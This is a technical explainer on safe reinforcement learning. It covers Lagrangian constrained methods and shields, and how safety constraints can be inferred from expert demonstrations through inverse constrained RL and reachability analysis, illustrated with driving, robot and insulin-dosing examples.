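# Learning safety constraints implicitly from expert demonstrations in reinforcement learning

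## Safe reinforcement learning and constraints nobody has written down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting and observing the results. The agent acts on an environment, such as a board game, a simulator, a robot's surroundings or a patient's metabolism. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The best-known success is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Engineers have since applied related methods to robots, energy systems and the tuning of large language models. Because the agent isn't given the right action in advance, it has to find it by trying different actions, and some of these do harm.

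Most methods in safe reinforcement learning, the subfield that tries to prevent this, start from safety limits that somebody has written down. Newer methods infer the limits from recordings of safe behaviour instead.

### Why trial and error reaches unsafe states first

Reinforcement learning is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$, such as the position and speed of a car. The agent picks an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. The agent picks actions according to its policy $\pi$, which is usually a neural network. One run produces a trajectory, the sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. The trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$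 (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In model-free reinforcement learning, which matters most here, it does not know $P$ and learns only from its own experience.

One obvious safeguard, a large negative reward for bad outcomes, cannot keep such an agent safe from the first day. As *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) explains, the agent has to violate the constraint often enough for the penalty to spread through its estimates. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, is an example. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows each action in each state, and after every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If a car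 drives off a cliff, the first fall lowers only the estimate for its last action. If the car was already too fast to stop, every other action at the edge would also have ended in a fall, but their estimates are still at their harmless starting values, and the maximum picks one of those. The car has to go over again with each of them before the penalty moves back a single step, and it must move back many steps to reach the stretch of road where braking would have helped. A neural network generalises between similar states, which may shorten the process, but it still needs some falls to generalise from.

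A penalty also lets an agent trade safety for reward. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere. If a shortcut causes a collision one time in a hundred, the expected penalty is 1 point, so the agent still comes out ahead on average if the shortcut is worth 2 points.

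### A budget for harm

One remedy takes safety out of the reward altogether. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, which might be 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, together with a budget $d$. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected sum of discounted costs. Most algorithms for this problem fold the two quantities back together with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

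$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Training updates the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and updates the multiplier by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The multiplier therefore grows while the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit $d$ and shrinks once the cost falls below it. Bista calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation", but because it is learned, the agent can do harm before the multiplier is large enough to prevent it. Suppose the limit is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the multiplier starts at zero. If the first batch of runs averages 11 units of cost, the multiplier rises to 1, but only after those runs have done the harm. Starting with a larger multiplier or setting the limit to zero is of limited help, because the agent must still take some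 costly actions to learn which ones are costly.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for constraint violations, is also slow to settle. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the instability to the policy's behaviour changing faster than the multiplier can follow. Training then swings between penalties too weak to prevent violations and penalties so strong that the policy becomes overly cautious. To reduce these swings, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and uses a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

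A policy that meets its budget may still be unsafe. The budget limits the average total cost of a trajectory, so if each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 5, the policy may take an average of about five unsafe steps per run (ignoring discounting). *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes such formulations as trading strict guarantees for average ones. Requiring safety in every state instead would in principle take a separate multiplier for each state. Zhang and colleagues approximate these multipliers with a neural network and report better safety and higher return than earlier methods, but the network also spreads an overshoot at one state to neighbouring states.

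These concerns matter mainly when an agent has to learn on the real system, because a simulated car that drives off a cliff does no harm.

### Shields

Researchers in a different tradition, formal methods, try to prove that a system will never do certain things. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to learning agents by adding a shield, a component that stops unsafe actions before they reach the environment. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and substitutes a safe one if the choice is unsafe.

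Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter per second; between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to spare the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, which depends on the water level in a way nobody has told it. The safety rules, by contrast, fit into a short formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

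$$G(\textit{level} > 0) \wedge G(\textit{level} < 100) \wedge G\bigl((\textit{open} \wedge X\,\textit{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\textit{close} \wedge XXX\,\textit{close}\bigr)$$

and a fourth clause that mirrors the third with "open" and "close" exchanged. $G$ means "at every moment" and $X$ "one second later", so the third clause reads: if the valve is open now and closed in a second, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

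A program computes the shield in advance from this formula and the flow rates by solving a game between the environment, which can change the water level in any way the flow rates allow, and a player who operates the valve. The program finds every situation from which the valve player can obey the formula forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to stay within that set. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and may admit 6 litres while nothing flows out, which would take the tank from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 to the forbidden 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. Planning ahead in the same way makes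 a car brake well before the cliff, so the agent need not fall even once.

Shields have since become easier to build and can now allow some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates a model of a small grid world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and gives the agent a mask of allowed actions at each training step. In one of its worlds, a slippery cliff beside lava, the designer sets the tolerated risk at 0.01 or 0.001, which determines how far the agent must stay from the lava.

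The placement and timing of a shield affect what the agent learns. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents that had a shield in front of them throughout training with agents that trained freely and got a correcting shield afterwards. The agents shielded during training did better because they had learned a nearly optimal strategy within the shield's limits, while the others could learn an unsafe strategy that the shield then kept interrupting. Protection also doesn't have to slow learning. Schoellig and colleagues trained an agent to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, with a filter that kept the cart between two positions on its track. The filtered agent needed fewer interactions than the unfiltered one to reach high returns.

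### What somebody has to write first

The Lagrangian methods need a cost function that measures how harmful an action is in a given state. A shield needs a specification and a model of the environment, though the model can be coarse. The tank's shield uses only the limits on flow and nothing about the heater, and Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the full dynamics may remain unknown. But the limits must hold in the real tank. If it drains faster than the model allows, the shield no longer guarantees safety.

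In insulin dosing, one of these pieces is easy to supply and the other is hard. A person with type 1 diabetes takes insulin to lower blood glucose; too little leaves it high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The specification is a range of glucose values, which any clinician could supply, and a cost function could count the readings outside it. But those readings come after the dose, so a Lagrangian method would learn which doses are harmful only after the patient had received some. A shield would have to block those doses in advance, so its designer would need the counterpart of "between 0 and 1 litre per second": a bound on how far glucose can drop in the hours after a given dose in this patient, whatever they eat and however much they move. If the bound is too tight, the shield could allow a dose that is dangerous on a day when the patient skips lunch, but a bound loose enough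 to cover that day could make it block doses the patient needs.

Driving among people is harder still because the specification is also incomplete. Some rules are easy to write as formulas, such as those Alshiekh and colleagues list: stay in the correct lane, never jump a red light, never exceed the speed limit. But a careful driver also gives extra room to a cyclist who looks unsteady and slows down when a ball rolls into the road, and no one has a formula for "looks unsteady". A model would also have to cover what the cyclist might do next. Fiorino (2026) raises the same problem with simulators in his doctoral dissertation at the Politecnico di Torino, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*. Training in simulation avoids real accidents but requires an accurate simulator, and he considers it impractical to model every possible response in an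 interaction with human beings. Schoellig and colleagues note that researchers have begun to build commonsense safety specifications for everyday settings, which may narrow the gap, though people still have to get those specifications right.

Earlier work has already learned part of the missing knowledge from data. Dalal and colleagues were motivated by data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay under fixed thresholds. They trained a network to predict how each such quantity would respond to an action, then made the smallest change to the agent's chosen action that kept every prediction under its threshold. In their simulations, the agent broke no constraint during training. The method needs no hand-built model, but someone must still write down the thresholds. The network also learned from 1,000 episodes per task of purely random actions, ending early if a constraint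 broke, so the unsafe exploration took place before the agent's training. They also suggested that when an agent has a limited set of actions, a classifier trained on old logs could recognise violations and rule out the unsafe actions. The classifier could only learn this from logs that contain violations.

### Safe trajectories in, a filter out

Hospitals and vehicle fleets tend to have the opposite kind of log, long records of experts at work in which nothing went wrong. The experts kept within limits they may never have put into words. These limits are implicit because they appear only in the experts' behaviour, whereas one can evaluate an explicit constraint, such as the tank formula or a cost function, on its own.

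Fiorino proposes the Safety Transformer, a sequence model trained only on safe trajectories. At each step it scores the actions available to the agent and blocks those that score too low, while the agent learns its task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The model acts as a preemptive shield, but it is learned from the trajectories and doesn't require anyone to supply a formula or a model of the environment. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from similar records but infers an explicit constraint function from them.

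Someone still has to decide what counts as safe when choosing the recordings, but this is easier than writing a shield. To label a finished trajectory safe, a person only has to check that it never entered an unsafe state. For a glucose record, that means reading the values rather than predicting what a dose will do.

The method differs from imitation learning, which also starts from demonstrations. In imitation learning, the agent either learns to take the same action as the demonstrator in each state (behaviour cloning) or infers the reward the demonstrator seemed to pursue and then optimises it (inverse reinforcement learning). The demonstrations therefore have to show the task done well, whereas those used to train a filter need only be safe. For example, recordings of someone driving around a town without hitting anything could train a filter for a delivery van, even if the driver never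 made a delivery. The agent controlling the van would still have to learn the route from its own rewards, and might become much better at deliveries than anyone in the data.

Offline reinforcement learning differs in that it learns the task itself from a fixed dataset of past interactions and their rewards, without interacting with the environment during training. This avoids unsafe exploration, but Schoellig and colleagues point out that it leaves the method open to distribution shift, where the trained policy may encounter states and actions that the dataset hardly covers and that it had no chance to try beforehand. An agent behind a filter does explore, on the real system if necessary, and corrects its reward estimates as it goes. Only the filter depends on the fixed dataset, so a gap in the recordings affects which actions the agent may try, but the agent learns about the permitted actions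 from its own experience.

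## What safe demonstrations reveal about a constraint

Safe demonstrations show only some of the behaviour a constraint permits, with no examples of what it forbids. Anyone inferring the constraint has to decide how much of the undemonstrated behaviour to treat as forbidden, because the demonstrations alone don't determine this.

### Many constraints fit the same recordings

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, count the possible unsafe regions on a grid of 25 cells. A robot crosses the grid from various starts to various goals while avoiding an unsafe region, which the learning program has to find. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$ possible unsafe regions, about 34 million. A safe demonstration rules out every region that contains a cell on its path. Their four demonstrations cross 17 different cells, so the other 8 could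 each be safe or unsafe, and $2^8 = 256$ regions still fit. These range from no unsafe cells to all eight, which would forbid everything the expert didn't do. More safe demonstrations can show that more cells are safe, but they can't by themselves show that a cell is unsafe.

A filter that forbids nothing provides no protection, while one that forbids every unseen state confines the agent to the paths the experts took. In a continuous system, the stricter filter would block nearly every state, because a car, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. A method therefore needs a rule for which unseen states are similar enough to the recorded ones. The designer chooses this rule, or it results from how a neural network happens to generalise. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the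 usual rule in inverse constrained reinforcement learning is to look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. Applying it requires an assumption about what the expert would have done without the constraint.

### When a detour is evidence

Suppose a van driver goes from a depot to a hospital. The route over a bridge takes 4 minutes and the ring road takes 10, but she takes the ring road in every recording. If she knows the town and wants to arrive as early as possible, something on the bridge route is probably off limits, perhaps because the bridge can't carry the van. If her only aim was to drive safely, the detour shows nothing about the bridge, because she may take the ring road for the view or to buy petrol.

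Even a skilled expert may take a detour for reasons unrelated to safety. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with competent experts whose controls force them into inefficient movements. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may swing it in a wide arc because the joystick doesn't allow a more direct movement. A program that assumed the arc was meant to avoid danger would unnecessarily forbid the direct path.

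Even an expert in a hurry reveals only that the bridge route goes wrong somewhere. If the route has three stretches that no recording covers, there are eight combinations of safe and unsafe, and the detour rules out just the one in which all three are safe. Chou and colleagues narrow this down by changing a demonstrated path at a single point. If the changed path would be cheaper and differs from the safe one in one cell only, that cell must be unsafe. On their grid, where the expert takes the shortest safe path, the assumption of optimality makes a large difference to the number of unsafe regions that still fit:

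| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming only that the expert was safe | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Assuming also that the expert took the shortest safe path | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three candidates differ in which of two cells they mark as unsafe. No shorter path runs through only one of these cells, so the demonstrations show that at least one is unsafe but not which.

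Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on the method. If the robot moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, the method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe region's edge. For example, any path to the middle of a pond also crosses the rim, so danger at the rim alone would explain why the expert stayed away. This limit matters little to a robot that starts outside, since it can't reach the middle without crossing the rim. It matters more if parts of the rim haven't been proved unsafe. Where a demonstrated path is already straight, no alternative is shorter, so the path provides no evidence about the ground on either side.

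### A more rewarding alternative must break the constraint

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turn the driver's case into a lemma. Their setting is deterministic, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A constraint function $c(s,a)$ is positive for forbidden actions and zero or negative for permitted ones. The expert acts until time $T$, and no permitted trajectory from the same start earns a higher return. At some time $i$ on the expert's path, replace the next $H$ actions with others, beginning from the same state, and score the replacement by

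$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H V^*(s_H).$$

Here $s_0$ is the expert's state at time $i$, and $V^*(s_H)$ is the highest return obtainable in the time left after the replacement while satisfying the constraint. If no permitted continuation exists, $V^*(s_H) = -\infty$. According to the lemma, if the replacement scores higher than the expert's $H$ actions, then $c(s_h, a_h) > 0$ for at least one step of the replacement.

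The proof is by contradiction. From time $i$ onwards, the expert's actions must be the best permitted ones, since otherwise a better permitted ending would give a permitted trajectory with a higher return than the expert's. The score of the expert's own actions is therefore the return the expert earns from time $i$ to the end. Now suppose the replacement scored higher without breaking the constraint at any step. Its score can't be $-\infty$, so a permitted continuation exists. Following the replacement with the best such continuation gives a permitted trajectory that starts from the same state and has a higher return than the expert's. This contradicts the expert's optimality, so the replacement must break the constraint at some step.

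If the driver loses one point per minute, the driver's ring road route scores −10 and the bridge route −4, so the bridge route must contain a forbidden step. The term $V^*$ adds the value of the continuation, which matters for shortcuts that only look good at first. An alley that saves a minute but then requires five minutes of backtracking scores well over its own length. It scores worse than the driver's route once the continuation is included, so the comparison doesn't show whether the alley is allowed.

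Zhang, Chou and Chiu present their premises as sufficient conditions that they don't expect to hold exactly. One premise is that the reward is the one the expert pursued. If the driver was also avoiding a toll, the bridge is no better by her measure, and anyone who applied the lemma using only travel time would conclude that a legal bridge was forbidden. When the researchers replaced the true reward in their learning algorithm with a network trained to predict its values, the resulting agents broke the constraint more often, on average, in all five of their simulated robot tasks.

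The expert also has to be globally optimal, meaning that no permitted alternative is better, even one very different from the demonstrated route. If the driver has never noticed a legal side street that saves two minutes, the lemma would wrongly imply that the street is forbidden. Chou and colleagues allow for an expert whose cost exceeds the optimum by at most a known fraction $\delta$. Only alternatives that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ are then certain to be unsafe. With $\delta = 0.25$, a 10-minute drive shows that any route under 8 minutes is unsafe, but a 9-minute route may be a safe one the driver missed. When $\delta$ is large, few alternatives can be shown to be unsafe.

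The dynamics model has to be accurate because the driver never demonstrates the alternative, so the model must predict where it would lead. If the model predicts that the van can take a corner at 60 km/h, when in reality it would run wide and lose time, the driver's slower cornering looks like obedience to a speed limit. A model learned only from demonstrations is least reliable away from them, which is where the alternatives lie. Errors in $V^*$ cause similar mistakes. If the estimate misses the backtracking that a legal alley would require, the alley looks forbidden because the driver avoids it.

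The rule nevertheless did well in simulation. Zhang, Chou and Chiu applied it with learned dynamics and learned continuation values, then checked the alternatives it selected against the true constraint. In each of the five tasks, at least 92% of these alternatives contained a violation. But violations were common in some of the tasks anyway. For a two-legged walking robot with a speed limit, 97% of the states in the selected alternatives broke the limit, only 1.3 times the rate in a benchmark dataset of less skilled behaviour. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the ratio was 3.75, which is much stronger evidence for the rule.

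The lemma doesn't apply to harms that bring no reward. The driver never steers into the river, but an unconstrained driver trying to reach the hospital wouldn't either, so we can't infer from her recordings that the river is forbidden.

The recordings used to train a Safety Transformer need only be safe, so the lemma doesn't apply to them. A model trained on them can learn how careful people usually behave. It blocks an action because the action looks unlike the recordings, which is weaker evidence of danger than an expert passing up a reward.

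### What safe behaviour guarantees without the reward

Some guarantees need no knowledge of the reward at all. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, describe each policy by a few features, for instance the time a car spends above 50 km/h and the time it spends close to the car ahead. The policy's feature expectations $f(\pi)$ are the discounted totals it produces on average. They assume that every cost is linear in the features, so that each constraint has the form $\phi \cdot f(\pi) \le \xi$, with weights $\phi$ and a limit $\xi$ that the learner doesn't know. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are both safe, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

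$$\phi \cdot \bigl(\lambda f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) f(\pi_2)\bigr) = \lambda\, \phi \cdot f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\, \phi \cdot f(\pi_2) \le \xi.$$

Any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of those of safe demonstrators is therefore safe too, whatever the constraint weights and limits are. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

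Anna and Ben are both safe drivers. Anna drives fast but keeps her distance, and her feature expectations for speed and closeness are (6, 1). Ben drives slowly but close to the car ahead, and his are (2, 3). The hull of these two demonstrations is the line segment between them, and its midpoint is (4, 2). A driver can achieve the midpoint by tossing a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive like Anna or like Ben. A policy at (6, 3), as fast as Anna and as close as Ben, is outside the hull and could well be unsafe. If the true limit were $f_1 + 2f_2 \le 8$, both drivers would just meet it, but this policy would have a total of 12.

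More surprisingly, the cautious policy (2, 1) is outside as well, although it combines Ben's speed with Anna's distance. Linearity alone doesn't imply that less of a feature is safer. A limit of $-f_1 - 2f_2 \le -8$, which would penalise timid driving, also fits both drivers, and the cautious policy breaks it with a score of −4. A designer who knew that both features only do harm could admit the cautious policy, but would then be specifying part of the constraint by hand.

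Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe. For every policy outside the hull, there are rewards and costs under which that policy is unsafe even though all the demonstrators behaved optimally. So if the reward is unknown, knowing that the demonstrators are optimal as well as safe does not enlarge the set of policies guaranteed to be safe. The guarantee applies to averages, as do the cost budgets of a constrained Markov decision process, and it holds only approximately when the number of trajectories is finite. Halving the tolerated overshoot takes about four times as many trajectories from each demonstrator.

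Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that keeping a learner inside the hull makes it replay what the experts did, which can leave it far from optimal on a new task. This is true when the features record every state and action separately, because any policy in the hull must then behave like a mixture of the demonstrated policies. Coarser features give the learner more freedom. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars turning left or right at a junction, then looked for a policy that would drive straight on. The policies they found were safe and performed well, though the method needed around 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stood still before the junction.

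### Several tasks, one constraint

Kim and colleagues assume that the reward is known and use demonstrations of several tasks to narrow down the constraint. With a single task, their method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. The method compares the expert with a learner that pursues the same reward and searches for the constraint that best separates the two. If training also rewards the learner for varied behaviour, as is common, the learner will visit every state it can reach. The easiest way to separate it from the expert is then to forbid every state the expert didn't visit.

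Recordings of other tasks in the same town improve coverage, the share of possible safe behaviour that appears in the demonstrations. A street that the hospital driver never uses may lie on the way to the school, and one trip to the school shows that it is safe. Other tasks can also reveal limits that the hospital trips did not. A driver delivering to a boathouse could save time by cutting across the riverbank, so if she takes the road, the bank is probably off limits.

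Kim and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so counted as a violation. The learner had to work out where the walls were from demonstrations of ten tasks with different starts or destinations. When trained on one task's data, it learned nonexistent walls that blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network on each task and averaging their outputs failed too, presumably because if only one expert had used a corridor, the other nine networks treated it as blocked. A single network trained on all ten tasks together recovered the maze approximately.

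Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more data. A constraint that can assign a different cost to every pair of state and action has $|S||A|$ unknown numbers. Kim and colleagues show that $|S||A|$ optimal experts are enough to determine it (up to scale), provided that each would have earned more by breaking the constraint and that none behaves like a mixture of the others. For a grid of 25 cells with four moves, that means 100 experts. They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, a learner given enough tasks will, on average, be nearly as safe and successful as the experts. It could still do much worse on an unusual task.

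The tasks must also share the constraint. If the recordings include an ambulance driving through red lights in an emergency, pooling them could result in a learned constraint that allows the delivery van to do the same.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with skilled experts, many tasks and a correct reward, the learned constraint may not be the one the experts had in mind. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver in a forest who wants to avoid hitting trees. The failure set is the set of states where the car has hit a tree. A car moving at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a tree, hasn't failed yet, but it will if it needs 20 metres to stop and has no room to swerve. For this reason, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes satisfying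 a constraint at one moment from being safe. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves.

A learner can't tell from safe demonstrations whether the expert is avoiding the tube or only the failure set. An expert who avoids every tree must also stay out of the tube, because entering it would lead to a crash, and staying out of the tube means avoiding the trees, because the failure set lies inside it. The two constraints therefore permit the same policies and have the same best policy.

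Qadri and colleagues go on to prove that an idealised form of inverse constraint learning picks out the tube. It starts with a learner that has no constraint and trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The ideal classifier gives state $s$ the value

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state. If the learner visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube, this value is infinite on the tube and finite everywhere else.

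Real experts don't visit every safe state, though, and the safe states they miss also get an infinite value. With ordinary recordings, the ideal classifier would therefore mark the tube plus any safe states the experts missed. The definition of the tube also allows for the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment, so an expert may pass through part of it unharmed on a calm day.

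In an experiment by Qadri and colleagues, a simulated car had to get round a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it about. One version of the car had roughly twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. The constraints learned from about 200 demonstrations resembled the tubes calculated from the equations of motion, and the less agile car had the larger tube. For a very agile car, the tube is almost the same as the obstacle. Much of the earlier work used agile systems, which gave the impression that the method recovers the obstacle itself.

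The tube is more useful for a filter to learn, because the filter has to step in while braking still helps. This is also true for insulin, because an agent can't take back a dose. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on this result by using a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then training a filter on the labels. In four simulated systems, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the true labels. The method assumes that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. Yang and Sibai note that if the expert departs from the controller for other reasons, the learned constraint becomes too conservative.

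The tube, unlike the failure set, depends on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² stops within 20 metres, while a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. A constraint learned from lorry drivers would forbid the car from being 30 metres from an obstacle at that speed, although the car could stop with 10 metres to spare. In a tight space, this constraint might leave the car with no permitted route.

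The opposite transfer, from car to lorry, is more dangerous for a filter. The car's constraint permits the state at 30 metres, from which the lorry can no longer stop. Qadri and colleagues show that an agent optimising its whole policy loses little under a constraint from a very agile system, because it still has to work out how early to brake to satisfy the constraint. But a filter that only checks whether the next state would be safe for the car would let the lorry reach 30 metres.

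One proposal for recovering the failure set is to learn a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and keep only the states that all the constraints rule out. Someone would then have to work out the new system's tube from its own dynamics, which a filter learned from demonstrations was supposed to make unnecessary. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, so one patient's records may be a poor guide to safe doses for another.

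## Recovering the constraint as an explicit function

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) recovers the experts' constraint as a function of the state and the action. An engineer can evaluate this function anywhere, including in states no agent has visited. For the delivery van, she could colour a map of the town by the function's values, see that it forbids a harmless street no driver used, and correct the mistake before the van leaves the depot. She could also test the function on a list of known hazards and then reuse it in another van with different errands.

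A constraint carries over to new tasks better than a penalty does. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a shortcut earns 10 points and a detour 9, but the expert always takes the detour. Forbidding the shortcut would explain this, and so would a penalty of slightly more than 1 point, say 1.5. In a new task where the detour is worth only 8, an agent with the penalty takes the shortcut, which still earns 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent with the constraint stays on the detour. The difference matters if the shortcut is unsafe, for example because it crosses a weak bridge.

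A learned constraint gets harder to inspect as the number of state dimensions grows. Most recent ICRL methods represent the constraint as a neural network. An engineer can plot the network's output over a street map, but not over the 27 dimensions of a walking robot's state. She can still query the network one state at a time, but she can't see at a glance what it forbids.

### Train, compare, raise the cost

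The standard algorithm alternates between training a policy and correcting the constraint:

1. Start with a constraint function that permits everything.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, for instance with a Lagrange multiplier.
3. Run the policy and compare its trajectories with the expert's.
4. Raise the cost where the policy goes and the expert does not.
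5. Return to step 2, and stop once the policy reproduces the expert's behaviour.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop on a grid where the expert reaches the goal by a roundabout path. With nothing forbidden, the first policy heads straight for the goal. The expert never used that route, so the algorithm forbids part of it. The next policy takes another path the expert didn't use, and the algorithm forbids part of that too. After a few rounds, the expert's path is the best one still allowed.

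Most ICRL methods derive the correction in step 4 from a probability model of the expert, the maximum entropy model. It assumes that experts usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, and that expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a set $C$ of forbidden states and actions is

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z_C}, \qquad Z_C = \sum_{\tau'} e^{r(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau').$$

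Here $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward, and $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in $C$ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the $C$ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The reward is known and $C$ may not contain anything the expert did, so the numerator is the same for every candidate. Only $Z_C$ changes, and it shrinks most when $C$ rules out high-reward trajectories that the expert never took.

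The hospital driver loses a point per minute and can choose between the bridge (−4), the ring road (−10) and a farm track (−20). If all three were allowed, the model would put the probability that she takes the ring road at about 1 in 400. Forbidding the bridge raises this to 99.995%, and forbidding the farm track as well raises it to 100%. Forbidding the bridge thus adds 6 to the log-probability of each recording, while forbidding the track adds only 0.00005. Because even this small gain counts, maximizing likelihood alone would forbid every route that nobody demonstrated. ICRL methods prevent this by penalizing the size of $C$ or by stopping once the gain from forbidding another state is too small.

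Such a stopping rule doesn't always work. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, applied one to experts with different preferences, which the learner had to infer along with the constraint. On a grid of 36 cells, some experts preferred grass and others rocks, and none could enter water. Their algorithm repeatedly sorts the trajectories into groups, fits a reward to each group and adds forbidden cells. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, it marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several dry cells that neither kind of expert had a reason to visit.

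The maximum entropy model also allows for mistakes by the expert. If a legal side street would cut the 10-minute trip to 9, the model assigns a 27% probability to the driver missing it, so one slow trip is weak evidence that the street is forbidden. Because the model treats each trip as an independent choice, twenty slow trips in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 250 billion if the street were legal. But a driver who has never noticed the street will make the same mistake all twenty times, and the algorithm will count her habit as overwhelming evidence of a ban.

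In continuous environments, a program can't list all the possible sets $C$. ICRL methods therefore train a network $\phi_\omega(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that an action is allowed, and define the cost as $-\log \phi_\omega(s,a)$. The gradient that increases the likelihood is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{expert}}\Bigl[\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \nabla_\omega \log \phi_\omega(s,a)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Bigl[\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \nabla_\omega \log \phi_\omega(s,a)\Bigr].$$

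The expert's average lowers the cost along the demonstrations, and the policy's average raises it along the policy's trajectories. Where the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories overlap, these effects oppose each other. Liu and colleagues note that this slows training and can cause safe states to be misclassified.

### Learning a rule by breaking it

Estimating the policy's average requires trajectories from the policy. The online version of ICRL collects them by running the policy in the environment, which can do harm. In the first round the constraint permits everything, so the van drives over the weak bridge, and the cost of the bridge rises only afterwards. The next policy may then take another forbidden shortcut. Training each policy by trial and error adds further violations. Violations in a simulator would be harmless, but the simulator would have to show correctly where each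 forbidden route leads.

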